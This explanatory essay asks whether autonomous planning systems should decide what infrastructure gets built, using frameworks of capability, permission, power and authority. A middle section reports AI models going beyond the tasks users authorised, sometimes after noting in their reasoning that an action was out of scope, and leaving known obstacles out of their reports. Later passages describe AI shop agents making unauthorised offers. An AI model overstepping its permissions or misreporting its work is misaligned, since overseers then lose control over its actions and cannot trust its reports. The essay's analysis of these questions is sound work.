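# Capability and authority: should autonomous systems decide what gets built?

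## Decisions about what to build, and how machines come to make them

An autonomous planning system is software that works out what a power grid, a factory or a supply chain needs, and how to supply it, without a person directing each step. Researchers have built such systems for electricity grids, and simpler programs already run parts of electricity supply and purchasing. Whether such a system should decide what gets built is a question for engineering, political philosophy and law, because a power line or a factory changes the lives of people who had no part in planning it.

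Suppose that a regional electricity company will run short of power unless it builds either a transmission line or a gas plant. The line would bring electricity from wind farms in a neighbouring region and would cross farmland whose owners do not want to sell. The plant would stand on land the company already owns, at the edge of a town, and would burn gas there for decades. Customers would pay for either one through their bills. Assume for now that the company's planning system has compared the two better than its engineers could. The engineers could treat the comparison as advice, or they could connect the system to the company's contracting software, so that when the system selects the line, the software sends out orders and surveyors arrive at the farms.

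### The stages of a building decision

A decision to build something is a chain of at least eight activities, and different people usually carry them out.

| Stage | At the electricity company |
|---|---|
| Setting aims | The board and the regulator settle how reliable supply must be, what customers should pay and how much carbon the company may emit |
| Generating options | Planners draw up candidates: the line, the gas plant, perhaps batteries |
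| Forecasting effects | Planners estimate demand, cost, outages and emissions under each candidate |
| Ranking | Analysts weigh the forecasts against the aims and put the candidates in order |
| Choosing | The company commits itself to one candidate |
| Authorising | Regulators and permitting bodies allow the project, change it or refuse it |
| Carrying out | The company buys land and equipment, and contractors build |
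| Reviewing | The company and the regulator compare the result with the forecast and correct what they can |

Real projects return to earlier steps. If no candidate meets the aims at an acceptable price, the planners look for new candidates or the board relaxes the aims.

A project can take years to get built after it is chosen. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, DC. Since 2020, developers have signed agreements to connect about 103 gigawatts of new generation to it (a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor). POWER's *PJM’s First Reformed Queue Cycle Draws 811 Projects, 220 GW* reports that only 23 gigawatts had entered service by this spring. Developers withdrew another 26 after signing. The other 54 need nothing more from PJM, yet many of those projects are late, and developers name permitting as their greatest obstacle.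 Even if a planning system chose projects perfectly, people could still delay them.

### Where software already works

Electricity dispatch, which sets how much each power plant produces, is the oldest and most complete case. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, uses a program that matches generation with demand and manages congestion on the lines at the lowest cost (ERCOT training slides, 2026). Since 5 December 2025, the program has also set reserves in the same calculation (ENGIE Resources, *ERCOT Rolls Out RTC+B*, 2025). It calculates whether a megawatt from each plant or battery is worth more as energy now or as spare capacity, according to ESIG (2026), an association of power-system specialists. Because new instructions go out every five minutes, people write the rules beforehand and watch the results. The program ranks the plants,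 selects among them and sends the instructions, but it can choose only from plants that already exist.

Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes tools that work out what a shop should order and negotiate with its suppliers. The largest example is Walmart, which uses a negotiating agent from the company Pactum. Pactum says on its website that the agent has extended payment terms across thousands of suppliers, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. If the claim is right, the software is making decisions and carrying them out within limits the retailer sets.

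The US Army has tried AI both for drafting requirements and for evaluating bids. It is testing tools that draft requirement packages, the documents that define what the government intends to buy, and used one of them for two supply contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Fast-Tracks Procurement With AI*. An Army analyst also ran an AI platform on three real bids for a support contract at the White Sands missile range. The Army called this a test and denied that the output had influenced the award. TRAX International, a losing bidder, sued. The US Court of Federal Claims found that the AI evaluations had reached officials working on the award, and that several passages in the Army's evaluation of one bidder matched the AI's text almost sentence for sentence, according to National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny*. TRAX lost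 the case in September 2026 because it could not show that the AI had caused any actual error in the findings it challenged.

This is a small case of machine decision-making, but it illustrates how a ranking can turn into a choice. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026) reports that TRAX alleged the official who picked the winner had simply adopted the evaluation board's findings. An official who works that way would also adopt whatever a machine had contributed to those findings, without anyone having decided to let the machine choose. National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail* notes that US rules require the official to use independent judgment. As of late October 2026, the rules still did not cover how far evaluators may rely on AI, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards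 for AI* (2026).

None of these programs selects a power plant to build. The closest system to the electricity company's is a research prototype described in *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2026). The researchers prepare a regional scenario that specifies demand, weather, existing plants and a yearly cap on carbon emissions. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then propose limits on what the plan may build and where, and settings for batteries and reinforcements for local lines. An optimisation program computes the cheapest investments and the hour-by-hour operation within those limits, and a second program checks voltages and currents on sample local networks. The results go back to the language models, which revise the proposal or stop. The prototype keeps the cheapest design that has passed every check.

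Lee and colleagues ran this forty times, on ten scenarios from five electricity systems, and all forty runs ended with an acceptable design. It is unclear how much the language models contributed. Each search starts from a default design that permits every technology on the simulator's list, the optimiser enforces the carbon ceiling, and in three of the ten scenarios all four runs reached the same annual cost to the nearest thousand dollars, so much of the success may be due to the optimiser. The researchers propose two tests that would help to settle this, one against human experts and one against a fixed sequence of checks, but have run neither. The feedback loop does contribute something, though. In an earlier run on a Texas scenario, dropping a line upgrade cut the plan's annual cost by 0.22% but caused three hours of low voltage, and the agents restored the upgrade in the next round.

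The designs also differ from the countries' national plans. For Brazil in 2035, the runs produced 120 gigawatts of wind and no batteries, while the national plan has about 50 gigawatts of wind and 6.6 of batteries. For South Africa, they produced around 6 gigawatts of wind, compared with 26 in the national plan. Different assumptions about costs, retirements and delivery explain at least some of the gap. Still, designs that pass the same sort of carbon test can differ by dozens of gigawatts, and the test can't be used to choose between them.

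In terms of the eight stages, the agents generate options, help to rank them and choose when to stop, all inside a simulator. People set the aims and the acceptance rules. Nobody authorises anything, since the model contains no permits, financing or construction schedule. Even so, control over the early stages can settle a decision before it reaches the people who formally make it. The simulator's settings exclude new gas plants, so if the electricity company used this configuration, its second candidate, a gas plant, would never appear on the list. Somebody preparing the software would have ruled it out without any debate or vote, and a board that approved the "best" plan would have no reason to notice.

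Organisations that run power grids delegate much less to machines. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) identifies at least five AI agents for power-system operation and planning, some of which only advise while others run simulations. PJM uses HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, to review applications from new power plants. According to PJM (2026), the first round of its reformed process drew 811 applications, and the tool flags parts of the documents for further review. Among other things, it checks whether a developer has proved control of its site. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), ruled out autonomous operation of the grid and wrote that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever".

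### Automation and autonomy

Automation means following fixed rules. A system has autonomy to the extent that it chooses the means to an end, and sometimes the end itself, without case-by-case instruction. Although no person could do the calculation by hand, Texas dispatch is automation because engineers wrote the objective and the procedure beforehand, and the program applies them every five minutes. The planning agents of Lee and colleagues have some autonomy, because they decide what to try next based on the last trial's result. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that make software, documents and other digital products, makes much the same distinction. It describes work as agentic when intermediate results redirect later steps, which does not happen under a fixed schedule.

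*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy for supply-chain software. At the lowest level, people plan the work and the agent executes it. At the second, the agent also forms the tasks, and at the third it breaks a goal into smaller goals. At the top two levels, it interprets the goal. The goal belongs to a person at every level.

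That last claim is less true in practice than in theory. If the electricity company instructs its system to "keep supply reliable at a fair price", the system has to decide how many hours of blackout a year still count as "reliable", and whether the "price" includes the loss of a farmer's field. By answering these questions, the system sets part of the aim. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the carbon ceiling and the reliability tolerance as numbers that the agents could not relax, but a company can do this only for the aims it has written down.

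How independently a system works is also separate from what it is permitted to do, as Trumpler and colleagues insist. Texas dispatch has almost no autonomy, yet power plants across the state follow its instructions. The planning agents have much more autonomy, but nobody is obliged to build what they select. We therefore cannot tell from a report that an industry has started using an "autonomous" system whether anyone has to follow its output.

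### Public infrastructure, private production and production by machines

The same software raises different questions depending on who must live with the result. Public infrastructure affects everyone in its area, including those who objected. The farmers cannot avoid the transmission line by switching suppliers, and customers pay for it whether or not they wanted it. Better analysis does not always bring such people to agreement. In 2025 PJM asked the companies and other interested parties in its region how to connect large new users such as data centres. *Planning*, a chapter of PJM's annual report, describes three months of meetings that produced 12 proposals. None won a supermajority in an advisory vote, and the Board then drew up its own plan. A machine could have written another proposal, but its quality alone would not have given the other participants a reason to accept it as the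 decision.

A private retailer that lets software choose its stock is risking its own money and ordinarily needs no one's permission. Its suppliers can refuse its terms, at least on paper. But a small supplier that depends on one large customer may have little room to refuse when that customer's bot asks to pay later, and a factory's neighbours breathe its smoke without having agreed to it. The electricity company's gas plant is a mixed case, because it stands on the company's own land but affects other people through its fumes and their bills.

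Production run largely by machines is still mostly confined to simulation. In such a system, one firm's software would order from another's, which would schedule the factory and buy the materials, so people would not make most of the individual decisions. Trumpler and colleagues simulated a small version with the beer distribution game, a classic management exercise in which each tier of a supply chain orders stock from the tier above. They found only a weak overall link between an agent's autonomy and its tier's costs, but more autonomy helped the tiers nearer the producer and harmed those nearer the customer. This was one simulated game, and the sizes of such effects may not carry over to real firms. Still, it is a reason to consider more than whether each firm has authorized its own software, because the costs can fall on a different firm. People also could not keep up if they had to approve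 each order, so any human control would have to work through limits on the whole system.

The electricity company has three questions to answer. Can the system decide well what to build for the real region and its real aims, and not only in a simulator? Is it entitled to decide, and who could give a program the right to commit the company's money and the farmers' land? Who can stop it once the orders have been placed and the first towers are standing?

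## Capability, permission, power and authority

When the electricity company's engineers ask whether their system can decide between the line and the gas plant, "can" may mean four things. Capability is what a system can reliably bring about with its skills, tools and access. Permission is what a system may do because someone entitled to allow it has allowed it. Power is the ability to change other people's interests, options or beliefs, whether or not one is entitled to. Authority is the right to make decisions that others are bound to accept or carry out. Better forecasts would show only that the system is more capable.

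### How the four come apart

A locksmith at a stranger's door may be able to open it in a minute, but she has no permission to, and learning to open every lock in the city would not give her any. She does have some power over the stranger, because the stranger's belongings are within her reach. The planning agents of Lee and colleagues can design a grid for Texas inside a simulator without changing anyone's electricity bill, so they have capability without even that power.

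A transport minister who cannot read a budget is in the opposite position. If the prime minister appointed him lawfully, he can approve or cancel a railway, and officials have to carry out even a foolish decision as long as it is lawful. Some offices do require competence (a ship's captain needs a certificate), and a minister who blunders badly enough may lose his post. But until someone with the right to dismiss him does so, the decision remains his, even if engineers in the ministry would make a better one.

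Suppose that this minister signs whatever his adviser recommends. The adviser holds no office and can give no orders, yet a town gets a station because she favoured it. She has power without authority, and she would lose most of that power if the minister began to read the files himself. A regulator whose orders every company ignores still has the authority to give them, but it has no power over the companies.

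Someone can also have permission and little else. Some developers, for example, have PJM's consent to connect power plants that are still not running, and that consent covers only the connection. Permission always comes from a particular person or body, for particular actions, and it is invalid if the giver had no right to give it. The electricity company's board can let its system spend the company's money, but it can't let the system cross the farmers' fields, because the company doesn't own them.

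Permission also falls short of authority. If a farmer lets a surveyor onto her land, he may walk there, but his opinion that the route is good does not oblige her to sell. Authority would give her a duty to comply. So when the company connects the system to its contracting software, it may be giving the system permission to place orders, but it has not shown that anyone outside the company must accept the result.

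### Actions a system can take and actions it may take

Capability and permission are easier to compare as two sets of actions. C is the set of actions a system can reliably carry out, and P is the set of actions it has permission to take. Every action falls into one of four regions.

| Region | Example at the electricity company |
|---|---|
| In C and in P | The system compares the line with the gas plant, as the engineers asked |
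| In C, outside P | The system has a login so that it can read old contracts, and uses it to order steel |
| In P, outside C | The board lets the system value farmland, but it has no reliable data on local sales |
| Outside both | The system closes a public road to bring in the towers |

Most useful work lies in the first region, but an action there can still be a bad idea in the circumstances. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that employees often refrain from things they are able and formally allowed to do, because the circumstances are unusual or a professional duty forbids it. Software faces no professional consequences and may not detect unusual circumstances. Shajari's example is a trading program whose owners tested it in calm markets. If the market breaks down, the program and its credentials stay the same, but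 the owners no longer have their reason for trusting it with live trades.

Actions that the system is permitted to take but can't perform competently (those in P but outside C) cause trouble because people assume that someone competent is handling them. For example, land valuations that the system isn't competent to make still arrive on time and look like any others. Actions in neither P nor C need little attention until the system gets new tools.

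Actions in C but outside P are the main concern with autonomous systems. An upgrade, a new tool or a new login can suddenly enlarge C, while P does not change until somebody entitled to change it does so. Each improvement therefore tends to add actions that the system could take but should not. The owners can put some of these actions out of reach by withholding access, or they can rely on the system not to take them.

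Access is easy to mistake for permission. In its account of incidents during outside testing, OpenAI describes an exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The institute gave AI agents a live internet connection to download tools, but authorised them to attack only a simulated network. The connection made many other actions possible, but it did not authorise them.

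In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose model planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back. It also did not always report accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less inclined to stop halfway. This persistence may be connected to the overreach, since a model that is less likely to give up when something blocks its progress may also override limits that its user set on purpose. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described the balance between persistence and respect for such limits as difficult to find.

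Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra gave conflicting results. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But in its own simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than earlier OpenAI models. In some runs the model identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning and took it anyway, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports. No real system was harmed, and the institute cautioned that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

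Both results can be true because the tests put the model in different situations. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to warn that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Finding no failures in one test is therefore weak evidence about what a system would do with a contracting login and a deadline. The AISI result also suggests that explaining the limits more clearly may not be enough, since the model had already identified them in those runs.

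OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had by then resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, but only after cutting off their internet access. In the terms used here, OpenAI reduced C during training instead of trusting its models to stay within P. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which rates the new model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. A planner with the same tendency might report that the route is ready without mentioning that a farmer has refused to sell.

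### Power over other people

The philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes "power to" from "power over". "Power to" is close to ability, so a company with better software has more power to build things. "Power over" is a relation in which one party can get another to do what they would not otherwise do. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes three ways of exercising power over someone, and the electricity company's system could use all of them on a farmer. It could affect her interests directly, by choosing a route that lowers the value of her land. It could change her options, for example by ordering the towers on both sides of her farm first, so that her refusal would come too late to matter. And it could change her beliefs by sending her a forecast of blackouts.

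How serious such power is depends on what Lazar calls its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is the size and robustness of the effects, scope is the share of a person's life and choices that they reach, and concentration is the number of people over whom one party has power. The degree is high for a farmer whose house stands on the route and tiny for a customer who pays five dollars more a year, but the same decision costs two million customers a total of ten million dollars a year. Lazar illustrates how small effects on many people add up with an evenly divided electorate, where someone who could shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent might settle the result.

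Software changes the concentration of power more than its other dimensions. Before courts in several US jurisdictions began to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody could influence bail decisions in all of them except through legislation or the courts. Lazar observes that the chief executive of the company that makes COMPAS can now do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Planning software could have the same effect. If one vendor supplied twenty grid companies with software that had the option to build new gas plants switched off by default, as in the simulator of Lee and colleagues, that setting would shape the electricity supply of twenty regions whose boards had never discussed it.

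The power could belong to the vendor, the company or the system. On Lazar's account, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could have acted otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. A program that applies fixed rules fails this test, so the power in Texas dispatch belongs to the people who set the rules. A system that has learned its own behaviour and works at a speed and scale its owners cannot control may pass the test.

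Lazar thinks that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are already fairly clear cases. This is open to doubt, because their makers trained them, can retrain them and can switch them off, which looks like effective control, although nobody at those companies steers each conversation. The answer depends on whether it is enough to control a system's general behaviour or whether someone must also control each particular act. At the electricity company, the board holds the power on either view as long as it reviews each selection before the orders go out. If orders leave within seconds and the board sees only a monthly summary, the board is in control only if controlling the system's general behaviour is enough.

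Lazar's account is also deliberately limited to power that agents exercise. It sets aside the view that social structures have power over people too, though Lazar grants that theorists have not settled the matter. In the supply-chain game that Trumpler and colleagues simulated, giving the agents more autonomy hurt the tiers nearest the customer, even though no agent had set out to hurt them. On Lazar's account, those tiers may have been under nobody's power, so a study that looked only for power-holders could miss part of what goes wrong when machines trade with machines.

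Power can be great and benign but still unauthorised. Lazar holds that power must be justified by its purpose, by how it is used and by who holds it, so good results alone do not give its holder a right to decide.

### Formal and real authority

AI laboratories provide a current example of systems becoming more capable without gaining the right to decide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a system that can do research tasks lasting a few days under human direction, and says that people still set the research priorities. Anthropic reported the same month that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to the safety report that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, a capability rating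 that gives the model no right to choose what OpenAI studies.

The claims about who is in charge come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to produce its ratings. Even if the companies report honestly, people who set the priorities and must sign off on every plan can still approve nearly everything a machine proposes.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave the standard analysis of this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, as written in a law, charter or job description. Real authority is effective control over decisions, and it usually goes to whoever has the information.

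In their model, a superior has the formal authority to choose among several projects. Some are good, but at least one is so bad that nobody would choose blindly. The superior and her subordinate may each learn what the projects are worth. If she does, she picks the one she likes best. If only he does, he proposes his favourite, and she accepts because it is still better for her than doing nothing. If neither does, nothing gets built.

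Suppose the superior is informed 10% of the time and the subordinate 90%, independently of each other. She makes the choice herself in the 10% of cases where she is informed. In 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, only he is informed, and she follows his proposal. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough to act. She has full formal authority throughout and could refuse every proposal.

Suppose the subordinate is a planning system that is informed half the time. Its proposals then settle 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of decisions. If an upgrade makes it informed 99% of the time, that share rises to 89%, even though nobody has voted for the change or rewritten a job description. The superior could reduce the share to about 50% by becoming informed half the time herself. But studying projects takes effort, and she is likely to put in less of it as the proposals improve.

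The 81% does not measure harm, because when the superior and the subordinate want the same things, she loses nothing by letting him decide, and she saves time. She loses when they prefer different options, because she then gets his choice in most cases and her own only when she has done the work. Refusing his proposals on principle would not help her much, since in the model she would get nothing in their place.

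### Control of the agenda

A system that drafts the list of options can have more real authority than the 81% suggests, because a board cannot choose a candidate that never reaches it, such as the gas plant that the simulator's settings ruled out. This limits even a fully informed superior. Suppose the electricity company's directors would prefer batteries to the line, and the line to the gas plant, if they saw all three. If the list contains only the line and the plant, they will choose the line. They will have exercised their formal authority in full and judged correctly between the candidates they were given.

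Even a complete list leaves room for control if someone else sets the order of the votes. Take three directors who all know everything about the candidates:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Line | Gas plant | Batteries |
| B | Gas plant | Batteries | Line |
| C | Batteries | Line | Gas plant |

By two votes to one, the line beats the plant, the plant beats the batteries, and the batteries beat the line. Whichever candidate sits out the first vote therefore wins the second. For example, if the first vote is between the plant and the batteries, the plant wins it and then loses to the line. A program that arranged the board's papers could choose the winner by setting the order of the votes, without hiding anything, as long as the directors voted sincerely and their preferences ran in a circle. Often their preferences will not run in a circle,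 and then one candidate beats each of the others and wins in any order.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to the language models that companies buy as a service. He argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. In what he calls stacked delegation, the company may not control those options either, because the vendor has already trained the model towards certain values and the company can adjust only its own instructions and workflow.

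Park measures how firm the vendor's influence is by putting the same two-way choice to a model many times and counting how often it recommends each option. He then changes the description, such as by adding a crisis or competitive pressure, and checks whether the majority flips. If the model recommends one option with probability *p* under a neutral description, the smallest shift that brings it to an even split is ½ ln(½ / *p*) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − *p*)), a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The result is 0.51 when *p* is 90%, 1.61 when it is 99% and 2.76 when it is 99.9%. A nearly unanimous recommendation is thus much harder to reverse than one with a mere majority.

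Across 20 such scenarios, Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after this training, and found that the trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context justified it. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. Park had no versions of those models from before the training, so he acknowledges that the evidence about the cause of their rigidity is indirect. Buyers also want some rigidity, because it stops a model from recommending something unsafe under pressure. Still, if the electricity company's list never includes a certain kind of project, rewording the request may not make it appear, and the directors would struggle to find out whether the region's needs or the vendor's training was the reason.

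### Why a less accurate person might keep the decision

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior decides how much to learn. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) add an AI that does the learning for her, and ask whether she should let the AI or a human employee make the final choice. In the electricity company example, the superior is the company and the employee is a planner.

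The principal first assigns the decision to the planner or the AI. The planner then chooses how hard to work at finding out what the projects are worth, and the harder he works, the more likely he is to succeed. The AI finds out with a fixed probability and at no extra cost. The one without the decision can report what it has learned, and the other then picks a project. The AI picks the best project for the company. The planner picks his favourite if he knows which it is, and otherwise follows the AI's report.

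Write *E* for the probability that the AI is informed and *e* for the probability that the planner is. The company's best project is worth *B* to it, and the planner's favourite is worth a fraction α of that. The company can then expect:

- *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* if the planner decides
- *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* if the AI decides

If the planner worked equally hard in both cases, the company would never do better by letting him decide, since subtracting the first line from the second leaves *eE*(1 − α)*B*, which cannot be negative. But he works harder when the decision is his, because his knowledge then matters every time by letting him choose his own favourite over the AI's. When the AI decides, his knowledge matters only if the AI has learned nothing. The company may therefore gain more from his extra knowledge when he decides than it loses through his tastes. Athey told Miller (2020) that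 even where the AI would decide better, "you might still want to let humans be in charge" so that they pay attention.

Invented figures can illustrate how large the effect might be. Suppose the company's best project is worth 100 to the company and the planner's favourite is worth 95, while the planner values the company's best project 80% as much as his own favourite. Assume also that each extra bit of certainty takes him steadily more effort than the last, and that without any AI he would be informed 60% of the time.

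| AI informed | Planner informed if he decides | Planner informed if the AI decides | Company's value if he decides | Company's value if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 24% | 70.9 | 69.1 |
| 90% | 17% | 6% | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| 97% | 13% | 2% | 96.7 | 97.1 |

In the first row, the AI is informed roughly twice as often as the planner, but the company still does better if he decides. That advantage is nearly gone in the second row, and it reverses when the AI is informed roughly 93% of the time. Athey and colleagues prove more generally that once *E* is at least as large as α, the AI should decide, however hard the planner would otherwise work.

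The result also fails if the planner works equally hard whoever decides, or if he learns only what the AI has already found. The model assumes that he and the AI succeed independently at finding useful information, so he sometimes finds it when the AI does not. If he works from the AI's data and summaries, he will probably miss the same things, and letting him decide would then give the company nothing except his preferences. An organisation that keeps a person in charge for this reason has to make sure that the person has separate sources of knowledge. A planner who visits the farms might learn that a field floods every spring, which the system's maps may not show.

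Because a better AI makes the planner put in less effort, the company may prefer a less reliable one. In one version of the model, a planner without any AI would always be informed. With α again at 95%, each improvement to an AI with authority over the decision then makes the company worse off until the AI is informed about 47% of the time. The company may also gain from an "antagonistic AI", one biased against the planner's wishes, because the planner will work harder to avoid following it. Athey and colleagues derive these results from assumptions about effort and have no data on real employees, who might resign instead of working harder.

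The model concerns delegation, in which a principal grants authority but keeps the right to limit or revoke it. It assumes that a company already has the right to choose and determines to whom the company should lend that right. The figures of 70.9 and 69.1 measure value to the company alone, so a farmer's loss of her field would change neither.

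## The argument that the most competent should decide

The case for letting the electricity company's system choose between the line and the gas plant rests on its competence. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some decisions about what to build are better than others.
2. The system identifies the better ones more reliably than people do.
3. Whoever identifies them most reliably should have the authority to decide.
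4. So the system should have the authority to decide.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Better and worse decisions

Some options are worse than an alternative on every aim that anyone at the company holds. If a third candidate, an oil plant, would cost more than the gas plant, emit more and fail more often, choosing it would be a mistake whatever the company cares about most. Even a system that only weeded out such options would be useful.

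The line and the gas plant are harder to compare, because the line would take farmers' fields and the plant would pollute a town's air. People disagree about how to weigh these losses, and they may have no shared preference for a machine to discover. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure used to find it. We will assume for now that the board and the regulator have settled the aims, and that one candidate serves those aims better.

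### The record of human planners

People have a poor record on large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report on a database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. About 48% finished on or under budget. Only 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

The averages differ greatly by type of project, and so do the extremes:

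| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share of projects at least 50% over budget | Average overrun among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission lines | 8% | 4% | 166% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 16% | 14% | 109% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% | 116% |
| IT | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |

Most transmission lines cost roughly what their planners expected. The worst 4% overran their budgets by an average of 166%, which accounts for 0.04 × 166 = 6.6 percentage points of the 8% average overrun.

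An autonomous system would improve cost forecasts only if it removed the cause of their errors. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl studied 258 transport projects in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002) and found that 86% had cost more than forecast, with an average overrun of 28% across the whole sample. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as planners learn, but the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. The researchers concluded that promoters had understated costs to win approval. If so, a better forecasting system will change little as long as promoters control it, because a company that wants its rail line approved can enter land prices that are too low.

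Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui dispute this reading in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018). They object that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from an early estimate, made before engineers have settled what the project includes, so part of each overrun pays for a larger or different project. That would make the planners look less dishonest, but the early estimates would be no more useful to a board that has to rely on them.

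Planners can also correct their cost estimates with a simple table and no AI. Under guidance that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI wrote for the British transport ministry in 2004, planners look up how far similar projects overran and add a margin based on those overruns. A rail promoter who will accept a 20% risk of going over budget should add 57% to the estimate. A planning system should therefore be compared with a human planner who uses the table.

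### AI systems with a business to run

No AI system has planned enough power lines to have a record like this. The closest evidence comes from shops where AI systems made real commercial decisions. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs put a version of Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers.

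The shop lost money, Anthropic reported that June. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15, the model said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to pay into a nonexistent account. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After one of them questioned this, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was issuing them again within days.

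Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models, better search tools and a record of each item's cost. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making the model check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, which helped less. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

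The remaining errors were less frequent but potentially more serious. An engineer proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, and both AIs were ready to go ahead until a colleague pointed out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. The shopkeeper, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and declared an employee the chief executive. Many of the staff were trying to trick it, and ordinary customers might not, but a contractor bidding for a billion-dollar power line would have a much stronger motive to do so than the staff did.

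Andon Labs has since opened businesses to the public. In April 2026 it gave Luna, an agent built on Claude, $100,000 and a company card to run a shop in San Francisco at a profit. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people at the lab helped with the lease and permits, and that Luna failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 was left after five months, with about $20,000 in revenue and about the same in AI costs.

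These figures imply that the shop spent around $60,000 in total. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month, which comes to $37,500 for five months. After rent and AI costs, about $2,500 is left for all the stock and wages, which cannot be enough. The lab is probably paying some costs from another budget, in which case the real loss is larger than the reported one.

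Luna's handling of staff shows that a system can have a sensible rule and fail to apply it. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after the lab told it to look up its own rules. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that people at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The problem continued after Luna moved to a later model. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a day in July when an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue". The lab also stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably apply labour law, according to etailment.

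A Stockholm café that Andon Labs runs through an agent called Mona has had similar trouble. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the lab's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), Mona later stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food because some had gone unsold, and lunchtime customers walked out. The change reduced waste but left wrapped chocolate balls as the only food on sale, so Mona had solved the wrong problem. In November, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

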